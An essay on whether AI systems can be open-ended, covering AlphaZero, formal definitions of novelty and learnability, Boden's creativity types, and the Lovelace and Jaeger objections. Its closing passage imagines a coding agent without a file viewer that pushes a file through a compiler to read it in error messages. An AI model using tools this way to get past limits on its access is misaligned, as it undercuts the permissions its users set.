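# Whether AI systems can be open-ended or only make learned choices within fixed limits

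## What can be fixed in an AI system, and what "open-ended" adds

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human technology is another. A bounded system has limits, fixed before anyone uses it, on what it can output, what counts as success, or what it can do well. Some researchers hold that every artificial intelligence (AI) system, however capable, selects among options that its designers, training data and scoring rule have fixed. Others hold that some systems already come up with new problems, methods and results without a set end, or soon could. The two sides often mean different things by "fixed", so it helps to begin with how an AI system works and which parts stay the same while it runs.

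### How a system makes a learned choice

A conventional program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems instead use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes an example, a formula scores its output, and an algorithm slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The largest models repeat this cycle with billions or trillions of examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

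A chess program shows the whole cycle on a small scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position s and computes two things:

(p, v) = f(s; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, p is a list of probabilities, one for each move that the program can encode (4,672 of them, with illegal moves set to zero), and v is a forecast of the result. Before it moves, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that look probable and promising and that it has not yet tried often. The simulations yield a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it rests on looking ahead. AlphaZero picks its move from π and plays the game out.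 The result, z, is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then changes the weights so as to shrink this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² grows as the forecast gets further from the result. The sum, taken over all moves a, penalises the network when its probabilities differ from those produced by the search, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. The adjusted network plays the next games, and training continues this way for 700,000 steps from a random start. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest.

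A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, makes the same sort of choice with text. The situation is the text so far, and the options are short words, fragments of longer ones and punctuation marks. The network gives each option a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. They then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

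On its own, a language model only outputs text. A harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions (Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding"). With a harness, a model can work as an agent, using its tools over many steps and seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can open and edit files, run the program and read the error messages.

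### Five things that can stay fixed

Five things can be fixed in an AI system. The first is its action set, the elementary choices open to it at each step. The second is its objective, which is set by a scorer (a program, a model or a person) that decides whether an output counts as a success. The third is its training distribution, the range of cases it learned from and how often each occurred. The fourth is its weights, which normally stop changing when training ends. The fifth is the set of permissions and tools it has in use. Four ordinary systems differ a good deal on these five.

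| | Loan classifier | Chess program | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Action set** | Approve or decline | Legal moves | Word pieces | Word pieces, some of which spell out tool calls |
| **Objective or scorer** | Match with past repayment records | Win, draw or loss under the rules | In training, text prediction and ratings; in use, the user's request | As for the chatbot, plus tests that the code must pass |
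| **Training distribution** | The lender's past applicants | Positions from its own games | Text from many sources, then sample conversations | The same, plus attempts at programming tasks |
| **Weights after training** | Constant until the lender retrains | Constant once self-play stops | Constant within a conversation | Constant within a task, while files and notes change |
| **Permissions and tools** | None; staff or other software act on the result | None beyond making a move | Often a web search | Files, a command line and perhaps a network, as far as the user allows |

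The loan classifier is bounded in every row, and the limits reinforce one another. If a recession brings in applicants unlike any in the records, the classifier still approves or declines them, perhaps badly, and no part of the system can detect that the problem has changed.

The rules of chess fix AlphaZero's action set and scorer, but its training distribution changes as it learns. AlphaZero trained on games it played against itself, so each improvement led to positions that earlier versions would seldom have reached. Saying that such a system "only knows its training data" is true but not very informative, because the system produced that data.

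The chatbot's training objective is separate from the goal it pursues in use. Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building AI that outperforms people in all areas, points out that a Go program's goal of winning is exactly what its developers trained it for, whereas ChatGPT gets its goal from the user at the moment of use. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the text they act on changes. A model can write out intermediate steps, read them back as part of its input, and reach an answer it would have missed if it had answered immediately. The weights may also change between conversations, because developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release.

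A coding agent may have only a few tools, but one of them is usually a command line, which can run any program the agent can write. The agent can therefore build and use tools that nobody supplied, so much of the limit on what it does comes from its permissions. Permissions differ from the other limits because they are only as reliable as the software or training that enforces them.

### Why a short list of choices allows a vast range of outputs

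A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A game of 40 moves by each side involves 80 such choices, so the number of possible games of that length is about 35 to the power 80, or roughly 10 to the power 123.

The number of possible texts grows much faster. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 word pieces and writes 1,000 of them, enough for a page or two of prose or a program of perhaps a hundred lines. There are 50,000 to the power 1,000 possible texts, or about 10 to the power 4,699. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they include every essay, proof and computer program that fits into 1,000 pieces, even those no person has written. A program can also produce outputs far longer than itself.

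So a language model does "only pick the next word from a list", but we can infer almost nothing from this about what it can produce. Nor can we infer much from the huge range of texts it could produce, because a machine that drew word pieces at random would have the same range. Its chance of producing one particular text of 1,000 pieces would be 1 in 10 to the power 4,699. If training raised the probability of the right piece to 0.99 at every step, the chance would be 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of success on an easy task would be higher because many texts would be acceptable. In practice, a language model is limited by the probabilities its weights produce, and a possible output can be so unlikely that it would never appear in any number of attempts someone could pay for.

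### Narrow or general, bounded or open-ended

"Narrow" and "general" describe how many kinds of task a system can do, so "narrow" is not the opposite of "open-ended", though people often treat it that way. Aguirre's essay defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for anything else. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test: if the context or specification changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. A general-purpose model can do many distinct tasks, including some that its developers never trained it for individually. A language model can be general even though it is trained only to predict text, because predicting a legal argument, a recipe and a page of code takes different abilities, and the model learns some of each.

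A learning method can be more general than the systems it trains. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero's learning procedure general because it handled chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Generality also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out levels of it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), up to a system that could do the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

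A general system need not be open-ended, and an open-ended system need not be general. A system might learn any skill that people already have and then stop, while another might keep finding new things forever in one small field. The two properties are easy to confuse because one widely used scheme, by Morris and colleagues, counts learning new skills among the marks of a general system, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, and learning new skills can sound like a process that never ends.

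All four combinations have examples. The loan classifier is narrow and bounded: anyone who has seen enough of its decisions can predict the rest.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, as an example of a narrow system that is open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, whose researchers built AlphaGo. Under their definition, a system is open-ended if its artifacts, the things it produces that an observer can examine, stay both new and learnable to that observer. AlphaGo's artifacts are the successive strategies it arrived at in training, which included winning moves that professionals would hardly have considered. People who studied the moves played better against the program, and it went on to find strategies that beat them as well. AlphaGo could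 only play Go, and its action set and scorer never changed. A system can therefore be open-ended even when both of those are fixed, so any description of a system as "bounded" should specify what is bounded. AlphaGo counts as open-ended only while it is training, because once self-play stops, it is a single very strong player whose strategies an observer can in principle learn completely.

Hughes and colleagues classed the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended. They argued that a model that learns from a fixed collection of data must eventually stop surprising any observer who can model the same collection, though human readers may never notice because they cannot hold that much in memory. They acknowledged two gaps in this argument. Developers retrain models on new data, including some from the models' own interactions, and a model can recombine ideas in its current text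 while an outside check separates the valid results from the rest. Both gaps now matter more. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that improvements came increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use. The argument still applies to a model that learned from a fixed collection of text and answers from memory, but it is much weaker for an agent that runs experiments and is retrained on the results.

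Human science is both general and open-ended. Whether any AI system belongs beside it is the matter in dispute.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Much of the vocabulary in that dispute comes from Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher who wrote about creativity in people and computers. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she distinguished three ways in which new ideas arise. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploring means working within a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own, mostly unspoken, rules, such as a theory of molecules, a school of painting or a cuisine. Transforming changes or drops one of the rules that define the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Her example is benzene. Chemists took organic molecules to be strings of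 carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Friedrich von Kekulé's suggestion that benzene was a ring led to a whole branch of chemistry.

Exploring within fixed limits is valuable, and most professional scientists and artists spend most of their time doing it. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* compares it to driving off the motorway with a road map and finding a village that was on the map all along but that the driver had never seen. The space to explore can be tiny, as in noughts and crosses, where people have made every possible move countless times, or finite but astronomically large, as in chess.

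A conceptual space differs from an action set, though writers sometimes treat them as the same. Kekulé needed no new letters to describe benzene as a ring. A language model with 50,000 word pieces could write down a rule-breaking idea as easily as an orthodox one, so a fixed action set doesn't determine whether a machine can transform a conceptual space. The rules that would have to change are in the tendencies that training left in the weights, or in assumptions that a system writes down and then works under.

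Boden applied her scheme to programs from the start. The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s, recovered Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from the measurements of earlier scientists. She counted this as exploring, because the programmers had supplied the question by telling BACON to look for mathematical relationships, the simplest first. Programs that rewrite their own rules come closer to transforming. Karl Sims built one in 1991 that made random changes to image-generating code and let a person choose which images should "breed". Some changes nested one whole program inside another, and the offspring often looked nothing like their parents. The sculptor William Latham's own system allowed only small numerical changes, and its images were surprising but kept a recognisable style.

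The line between tweaking and transforming is a matter of judgement, as Boden admitted, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. This weakness matters when people use the scheme to judge AI. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes AlphaGo's move 37, a celebrated surprise from a match against a top professional, as exploring, and reserves transforming for ideas such as relativity and non-Euclidean geometry. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that language models can at most combine and explore, because they depend on a given distribution of text. By contrast, *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) treats transforming as another search operation, which a language model carries out by changing the assumptions that make a solution admissible.

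*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) goes further and calls the framework outgrown. It argues that the three labels let academics classify AI as sophisticated search, and therefore as "not really creative" and safe to use. That is a plausible description of how people use the labels, but a weak objection to the distinction itself. One of Boden's judgements shows how useful a definite claim can be. In 2009 she thought combining was the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program had anything like an adult's stock of concepts and associations. Training on internet-scale text has since supplied much of that stock.

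### What the evidence has to answer

Asking whether AI "is" open-ended runs together three questions that need different evidence.

When people ask whether AI systems can exceed their training, the limit they mean is the training distribution. Testing this requires tasks that differ from the training cases in a known way, so testers need to know something about those cases. An impressive output is weak evidence when nobody knows what was in the training data.

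One discovery, even a great one, doesn't show that an AI system can keep producing new things. To find out, researchers have to follow the system over time and check whether its output continues to be new or the novelty levels off, and whether its weights, tools or stored notes change along the way.

Whether an AI system can set its own problems depends on whether its objective is fixed. BACON's programmers chose its questions, and a chatbot gets most of its tasks from its users. AlphaZero played chess better than any human, but the only problem it worked on was how to win the next game. Hughes and colleagues describe agents that generate their own goals and then learn to reach them, though a person may still have written the rule such an agent uses to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing.

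## Definitions of open-endedness that can be tested

To test whether a system keeps producing new things, researchers need a definition of "new" that a system can fail to meet. Hughes and colleagues proposed one based on how well an observer can predict what the system will produce next. Other researchers have since adopted, extended and criticized it.

### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, and so on. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts has a statistical model that can predict any later one. A loss function measures how far off a prediction is, and ℓ(t, T) is the loss on artifact X_T when the observer has seen only the first t, averaged over any randomness in the artifacts.

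Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended for an observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to that observer. They are novel if, with the observer's knowledge frozen at a given moment, every future artifact is followed by one that is harder to predict. They are learnable if watching the system for longer beforehand makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

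Two imaginary televisions show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows static. Once a viewer has learned the statistics of static, the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the hundredth, so the static isn't novel. The second television switches now and then to a channel with arbitrary new statistics. The switches may surprise the viewer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

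The choice of loss function determines what counts as interesting, so the definition does not use the word. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who follows another laboratory's papers. She tries to anticipate the methods and ignores the fonts, so her loss function measures only her errors about methods.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss is the distance between the last artifact seen and the one to be predicted, so that ℓ(t, T) = T − t. Compare a system that develops forever with one that stops at artifact 100 and then repeats it.

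| Loss on artifact number | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Develops forever; observer saw 10** | 40 | 90 | 140 | 190 |
| **Develops forever; observer saw 40** | 10 | 60 | 110 | 160 |
| **Stops at 100; observer saw 10** | 40 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Stops at 100; observer saw 40** | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the first two rows, the loss keeps rising from left to right, which satisfies novelty, and the observer who saw more always has a lower loss, which satisfies learnability. In the last two rows, the loss stops rising at artifact 100, so novelty fails in the long run. But someone who watched only the first 100 artifacts would have no reason to suspect this.

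Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets both conditions over any length of time, and finitely open-ended if it meets them up to some horizon. The finite definition has to be slightly looser, because the last artifact before the horizon has no successor that could be harder. Only the finite version can be tested by experiment. The infinite version requires a harder artifact to appear eventually but sets no deadline, so observing a system for a limited time can neither prove nor refute that it qualifies.

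A single machine probably could not be infinitely open-ended. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) points out that every physical system is finite, so either the novelty runs out or it comes from outside the system. This is a good reason to test a system together with its surroundings. The same reasoning applies to a single human brain, so it gives little reason to single out AI.

The formula T − t also shows a weakness in the definition. If a point moves one step left or right on each coin toss, the best forecast of its later position is its present position, and the average squared error of that forecast equals the number of tosses in between, T − t. A random walk is therefore open-ended for an observer who cares where the point is, even though it never gets better at anything.

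### Adding improvement to the definition

Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make a general version of this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that an agent can keep producing new and learnable strategies without gaining any information that helps it perform better. Their definition instead measures how much an agent would need to know to perform as well as it does.

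They work with bandits, a simple setting in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the chosen action. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest possible I(θ; A), given an average reward of at least ρ

where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, the amount that the choice of action reflects about the environment. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time.

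A finite list of actions rules out open-endedness. Singling out one action among 1,000 takes at most about 10 bits, so no reward can require more knowledge than that. An infinite list is not enough either, because if the actions' rewards are unrelated to one another, the bit-equivalent grows at most with the logarithm of time.

To meet their definition, Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on. These amounts average −1, but about one in six is positive. The agent can turn on any finite number of switches, so it can always do better by finding more with positive values, but it sees only the noisy total. An agent that restricts itself to the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits. A standard algorithm that considers the whole row at once tries far too many switches, and its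 expected reward falls without limit. Starting with a few switches and widening the range over time works.

The result seems to contradict the earlier point that a system with a fixed action set can be open-ended, but much depends on what counts as one action. If one action is a whole text of 1,000 word pieces, each chosen from 50,000, the ceiling is about 15,600 bits, which is finite but very high. The definition is also far from usable for grading research agents, because it covers only bandits, where actions leave the environment unchanged, and it requires the designer to supply the schedule for widening the search.

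### Verdicts on existing systems

Hughes and colleagues judged systems by reasoning from published results, with a human observer in mind. Besides AlphaGo, they counted two systems as open-ended for a time. AdA, an agent that practised on a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for about a month of training, until the novelty began to level off. POET, which evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that have to cross them, was open-ended until its agents could master every course its format allows.

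Their contentious conclusion is that models trained on fixed data are not open-ended. The argument for it relies on the example of the television showing static, and assumes an idealised observer who can model all of that data. A narrower version of the argument holds for any observer. If someone repeatedly asks a model the same question, with the weights fixed and no memory of earlier answers, the answers are independent draws from one distribution, so on average the thousandth is no harder to predict than the hundredth.

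Measurements of repetition support the same conclusion. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of many models to each of 100 open-ended questions, and found that single models repeated themselves a great deal. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave models released over three years the same set of questions and a standard creativity test. The answers became less diverse over that period. They call the analysis preliminary. Similarity among answers to one prompt is also a different quantity from the loss of an observer who follows a developing sequence.

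Hughes and colleagues concede that the argument weakens once a model's outputs feed into its later inputs. When an agent runs a program and reads the result, its context changes, and so does the distribution from which it draws its next output. The same happens when a chatbot's user keeps asking new questions, though in that case the novelty may come from the user. The order of fixed material can also matter. Hughes and colleagues allow that a person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order might find them open-ended until her memory filled up.

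The same paper forecast that improving models by scaling alone, on passively collected data, would "soon plateau" and would not be enough to reach superhuman intelligence. This forecast was about one method, not AI progress in general, so the large improvement in models since 2024 does not refute it. Developers have since shifted towards the later training and extra computation that Bengio and colleagues described, perhaps because the old method was yielding less, or perhaps because the new ones were a cheaper way to improve. The forecast remains unsettled because there is no clean record of what scaling alone would have achieved, and the paper gave neither a date for "soon" nor a measure of "plateau". The accompanying advice, that progress would need models to learn from experience as well as from collected text, looks sounder.

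### Older and rival definitions

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines back to 1969. A writer that year argued that comparing a machine with people task by task could not prove it intelligent, because people can master infinitely many tasks and the comparison would never finish. By 2022, more than 200 machine-learning papers a year used the term, but very few defined it.

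Under their own definition, a process is open-ended if, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, it produces something that an observer considers new. They limited the definition to this one property so that researchers could study autonomy, curiosity and other properties separately. The drawback is that whether a process qualifies depends almost entirely on what "new" means. A program that prints the whole numbers in order qualifies if "new" means "not printed before". It does not qualify under Hughes and colleagues' definition, because an observer who has spotted the rule can predict every number.

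Researchers in artificial life, who build evolving populations of simulated organisms, have mostly approached the problem from the other end and asked what a world needs if evolution in it is not to run dry. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions For Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
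2. The evolution of new individuals must create new ways of meeting it.
3. Individuals must make their own decisions about how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system encodes individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) explains that the minimal criterion on Earth is to survive and make a physical copy of oneself. In Chromaria, the artificial world that Soros and Stanley built, a creature has to plant itself in a spot whose colours resemble its own. When they ran Chromaria with one of the four conditions unmet, it stagnated. This result supports the conditions better than their plausibility alone does, but a single world can't show that they are necessary everywhere or that they are sufficient.

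Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, does claim that his set of requirements is sufficient for open-ended evolution: individuals robust enough to reproduce, a medium that allows practically unlimited diversity, parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves, viable routes from one form to another, and a continuing drive to change. Both lists follow a long record of disappointing results. Taylor reports that most artificial evolutionary systems soon settle into a state in which nothing qualitatively new appears.

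A designer can check a system against such a list before running it, which is impossible with a definition based on predictions. The two kinds of definition may also give different results. AlphaGo may not meet Soros and Stanley's fourth condition, because the fixed size of its network limits how complex its strategies can be. An agent that writes programs of any length is more likely to meet it.

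None of the above separates small novelties from large ones. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) grades novelties by what an observer has to change to describe them, a scheme close to Boden's kinds of creativity. In a simulation whose creatures all slither, a creature with longer limbs than any before it is an exploratory novelty, because the existing description already covers limb length. The first creature to walk is an expansive novelty, because the description needs a new entry under its existing concept of moving forward on land. The first creature to fly is a transformational novelty, because it needs a concept the description lacks. The grade depends on the description chosen at the start, so someone whose description already included flight would grade the flying creature lower.

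Taylor counts an endless supply of exploratory novelties as open-ended, even in a fixed and finite space, as long as the space is too large to exhaust in practice. *A Matter of Time* (2026) reserves "strong" open-endedness for systems that change the rules by which they reach future states. A system with fixed rules stays within a space set in advance, however many paths it takes. AlphaGo's training would meet Taylor's standard but not the stricter one, even if both sides agreed on everything it did. Taylor's standard is more useful for asking what a system might do in the next few years, since no system will exhaust in that time a space that would take longer than the age of the universe to search.

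### The choice of observer

Whether a Go-playing system is open-ended can be judged only relative to a specified observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaGo's successors. An average player would be surprised early on, but the play would later become too strange for them to learn from.

Hughes and colleagues accept this and reply that open-endedness can be measured once the observer is fixed. The observer could be a group of people, a language model acting as judge, or a learning algorithm trained on the artifacts. Whoever sets the loss function must do so without knowledge of the system, so that they can't tailor it to the result they want. The paper leaves open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree.

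The reply is sound, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system qualifies. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition and acknowledges that it is subjective. *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, argues that its method meets the definition. Such a claim is strongest when the people making it named the observer and the loss beforehand and then compared predictions with outcomes.

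To test a research agent, one group of specialists could read its first 20 results and another group its first 60. Both groups would then forecast results 80, 100 and 120. The results are novel over that stretch if the first group's errors grow from result 80 to result 120, and learnable if the second group forecasts better than the first on all three. Real people forget things and follow false leads, so a single extra result will sometimes make their forecasts worse. For such cases, Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser condition, which requires only that seeing more results is unlikely to increase the forecast error.

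An agent could pass such a test without having explored its field thoroughly. Hughes and colleagues note that other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had not uncovered these strategies, even though it had produced years' worth of surprises for experts.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a paper about a simulation in which language-model agents live, reproduce and leave texts for one another, raises a harder objection. It argues that most existing definitions require researchers to specify in advance what to look at, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. Hughes and colleagues' definition is especially exposed to this objection because its safeguard is to fix the loss function beforehand. If that function measures how fast creatures walk, it won't detect that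 one of them has started to fly.

One option is to define open-endedness by the growth of the language needed to describe a system. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines a process as open-ended if each step adds propositions that were not available at the step before. This definition fits the first flight well, but it also counts trivial additions, and an observer can apply it only after the event.

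Another way is to measure the loss on the raw record. In a second version of their definition, Hughes and colleagues define the loss as the length, in bits, of the shortest description the observer can give of an artifact. With a complete recording of the simulation, nobody has to list "flight" in advance, because the recording of a flying creature will take more bits to describe. But a flickering background will also take more bits, so the observer again has to decide which details to discard.

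*TerraLingua* leaves that decision until afterwards. A language model reads the logs and describes what the agents did, without feeding anything back into the simulation. It can report developments that the designers never planned for, but only using concepts it already has, so the novelties that Taylor calls transformational may be the ones it is most likely to classify as something familiar.

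## Arguments that machines stay within given possibilities, and the replies

Measuring whether a system keeps producing new things takes time and a well-chosen observer. Several writers have instead tried to settle the question by arguing that no machine could get beyond what its makers gave it. Such an argument proves less than it seems to if it applies equally to the human brain, since people do come up with new ideas. It also doesn't help predict what an AI system will do if no observation could count against it.

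### Lovelace's objection

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She thought such a machine might one day compose elaborate music, but she denied that it could originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Her argument runs roughly as follows:

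1. A machine does only what people order it to do.
2. People can order only what they know how to specify.
3. Therefore, a machine originates nothing.

Lovelace's argument depends on whether "order" means specifying a machine's methods or its results. If she meant methods, she was right about every computer, but her conclusion doesn't follow, because a known method can have unknown results. If she meant results, AlphaZero is a counterexample. Its programmers specified how it would learn, but they could not have specified its moves, because none of them could play chess that well.

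Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what they would do. He blamed the objection partly on the mistaken assumption that the mind grasps all of a fact's consequences as soon as it grasps the fact, which makes working them out seem worthless. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake.

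Turing also applied the objection to people, arguing that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching. He proposed building a machine that could be taught like a child, and expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. The same is broadly true of people who train neural networks today.

Surprise alone is a weak test, because a random number generator also surprises people.

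### Small worlds and large worlds

A newer argument concerns the problems a machine works on. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, borrows the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1950s work on decision-making. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of steps to search through. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems are ill-defined. For example, a shopkeeper whose sales are falling doesn't yet have a problem that a computer could solve, because she first has to work out whether to look at her prices, her stock or the new shop across the road.

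Jaeger's argument has three premises:

1. An algorithm can work only on well-defined problems.
2. Turning an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one requires a judgement about what is relevant.
3. No algorithm can make that judgement.
4. Therefore, algorithms can deal with the large world only after a living being has defined its problems for them.

The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which Jaeger supports with a regress. To limit the search, an algorithm must first identify what is relevant. But identifying what is relevant is itself a search that needs limits, and so on without end.

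The regress shows only that nothing can specify a problem perfectly before starting work on it. Jaeger's own example of a bacterium suggests that a system can still judge relevance well enough to act. The bacterium distinguishes nutrients from toxins without completing the regress, because evolution gave it a mechanism that usually works. Bacteria that swam towards toxins died, and the survivors passed the mechanism on. Training can end the regress in much the same way, because it adjusts a network's weights until the network responds to the features of its input that help with the task.

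Jaeger would reply that people chose the task, whereas the bacterium's goal of staying alive is its own. Organisms continually build and repair themselves, and he argues that nothing can matter to a system that doesn't have to do this. A program can be erased and reloaded without any effect on its performance. This difference is real, but it concerns where a goal comes from. A system can be good at finding what is relevant to a goal that someone else gave it, just as a competent employee can.

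People who want to build general AI have raised a similar concern about goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that intelligence starts with forming problems, before solving them, so a system with goals set in advance cannot be fully general. A single goal broad enough to cover everything would not help, because any action that served one part of it would harm another. But they conclude that researchers should study how goals and boundaries form in self-organizing networks, and they intend their account to cover artificial systems. Even if fixed goals limit a system, it doesn't follow that a machine must always have fixed goals.

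Jaeger also claims that an algorithm has access to its whole world, because that world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on. This is true of a chess program that has the rules and the full board position, but not of an agent that opens an unfamiliar file or waits for the result of an experiment. The agent receives everything as word pieces from a fixed list, but the list does not determine what the file contains or how the experiment turns out. Jaeger points out that an organism grows its own senses, while engineers supply a machine's. This seems to make little difference to what either can learn, since someone with a cochlear implant hears new things through hardware that other people designed.

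Jaeger exempts the brain from the regress by denying that it works like a computer. But the regress would also stop a brain that had to define each problem exactly before acting, so brains must use good-enough mechanisms instead. Jaeger has not shown that programs can't use such mechanisms too.

The argument is hard to test because Jaeger classes a machine's successful behaviour as mimicry. In July 2026 he still considered judging which problems are relevant to be a fundamental difference between AI and living things, according to the show notes for the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026). Testers could examine the practical part of this claim by giving a system and several specialists the same records, without a question, and asking each to choose a problem worth working on. If judges who didn't know the source rated the system's choices as highly as the specialists',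 even in unfamiliar fields, that would be strong evidence against the claim that algorithms need people to pick out what is relevant, though it wouldn't settle whether anything mattered to the system.

### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a more specific argument about using objects. They start from affordances, a psychological term for the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals, such as a step that can be climbed or a locked door that prevents entry. When people improvise, they find affordances that nobody planned. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and an engine block can serve as a tractor frame, a paperweight, a wine rack (with bottles in the cylinder bores) or a tool for cracking coconuts with its corners.

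The argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use cannot be deduced from another.
3. An algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories and rules it starts with.
4. Therefore, an algorithm cannot find new uses, except those already implied by what it was given.

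Roli and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to open coconuts, and whose only tool is an engine block it has been using as a paperweight. The robot could deduce the solution if its program listed the block's hard, sharp corners among its properties and stated that coconuts are breakable and that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them. But then, they say, the programmers would have found the new use, and the robot would only have looked it up. Without that information, the robot could move about at random until it bumped into the block and registered that it was hard, but it would have no way to know that the block's hardness mattered and its position did not. If the solution took several steps, the robot could not tell whether it was getting closer, so it could succeed only by luck.

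The argument's weak point is the claim that algorithms only deduce. A computer does run a program deductively, since each state of the machine follows from the one before (apart from any random input), but the program's conclusions about the world need not be deductions. A weather program does its arithmetic exactly, yet its forecast of rain doesn't follow logically from the pressure readings and may be wrong. Similarly, a trained network can predict that a heavy object with hard corners will break a shell, even if no programmer wrote that rule, and a robot can then test the prediction.

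The lack of a complete list also does not prevent a system from finding the next item. Nobody can list every useful computer program in advance, but programmers keep writing new ones.

Roli and colleagues reply that learning systems rely on induction, which only generalizes over existing categories. Observing ravens can lead to the conclusion that all ravens are black, but it can't supply the concept of a raven. They accept that nobody writes out a deep network's categories explicitly, but say that the algorithm and the training set-up still fix them implicitly. However, "implicitly" can cover anything. If a network forms a category that surprises its designers, a critic can always say afterwards that it was implicit in the data, just as one could say that coconut-cracking was implicit in the laws of physics before anyone tried it.

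An improvising agent might count against the argument. A language model that suggested cracking a coconut on an engine block would be weak evidence, because the paper itself describes the trick and many other texts describe breaking nuts on stones. A better example would be a coding agent that has no program for viewing files and instead passes a file to a compiler, a program that translates code, so that the compiler prints the file's lines in its error messages. The compiler's developers wrote those messages to help programmers find mistakes, so the agent would be using the tool in a way they did not intend.

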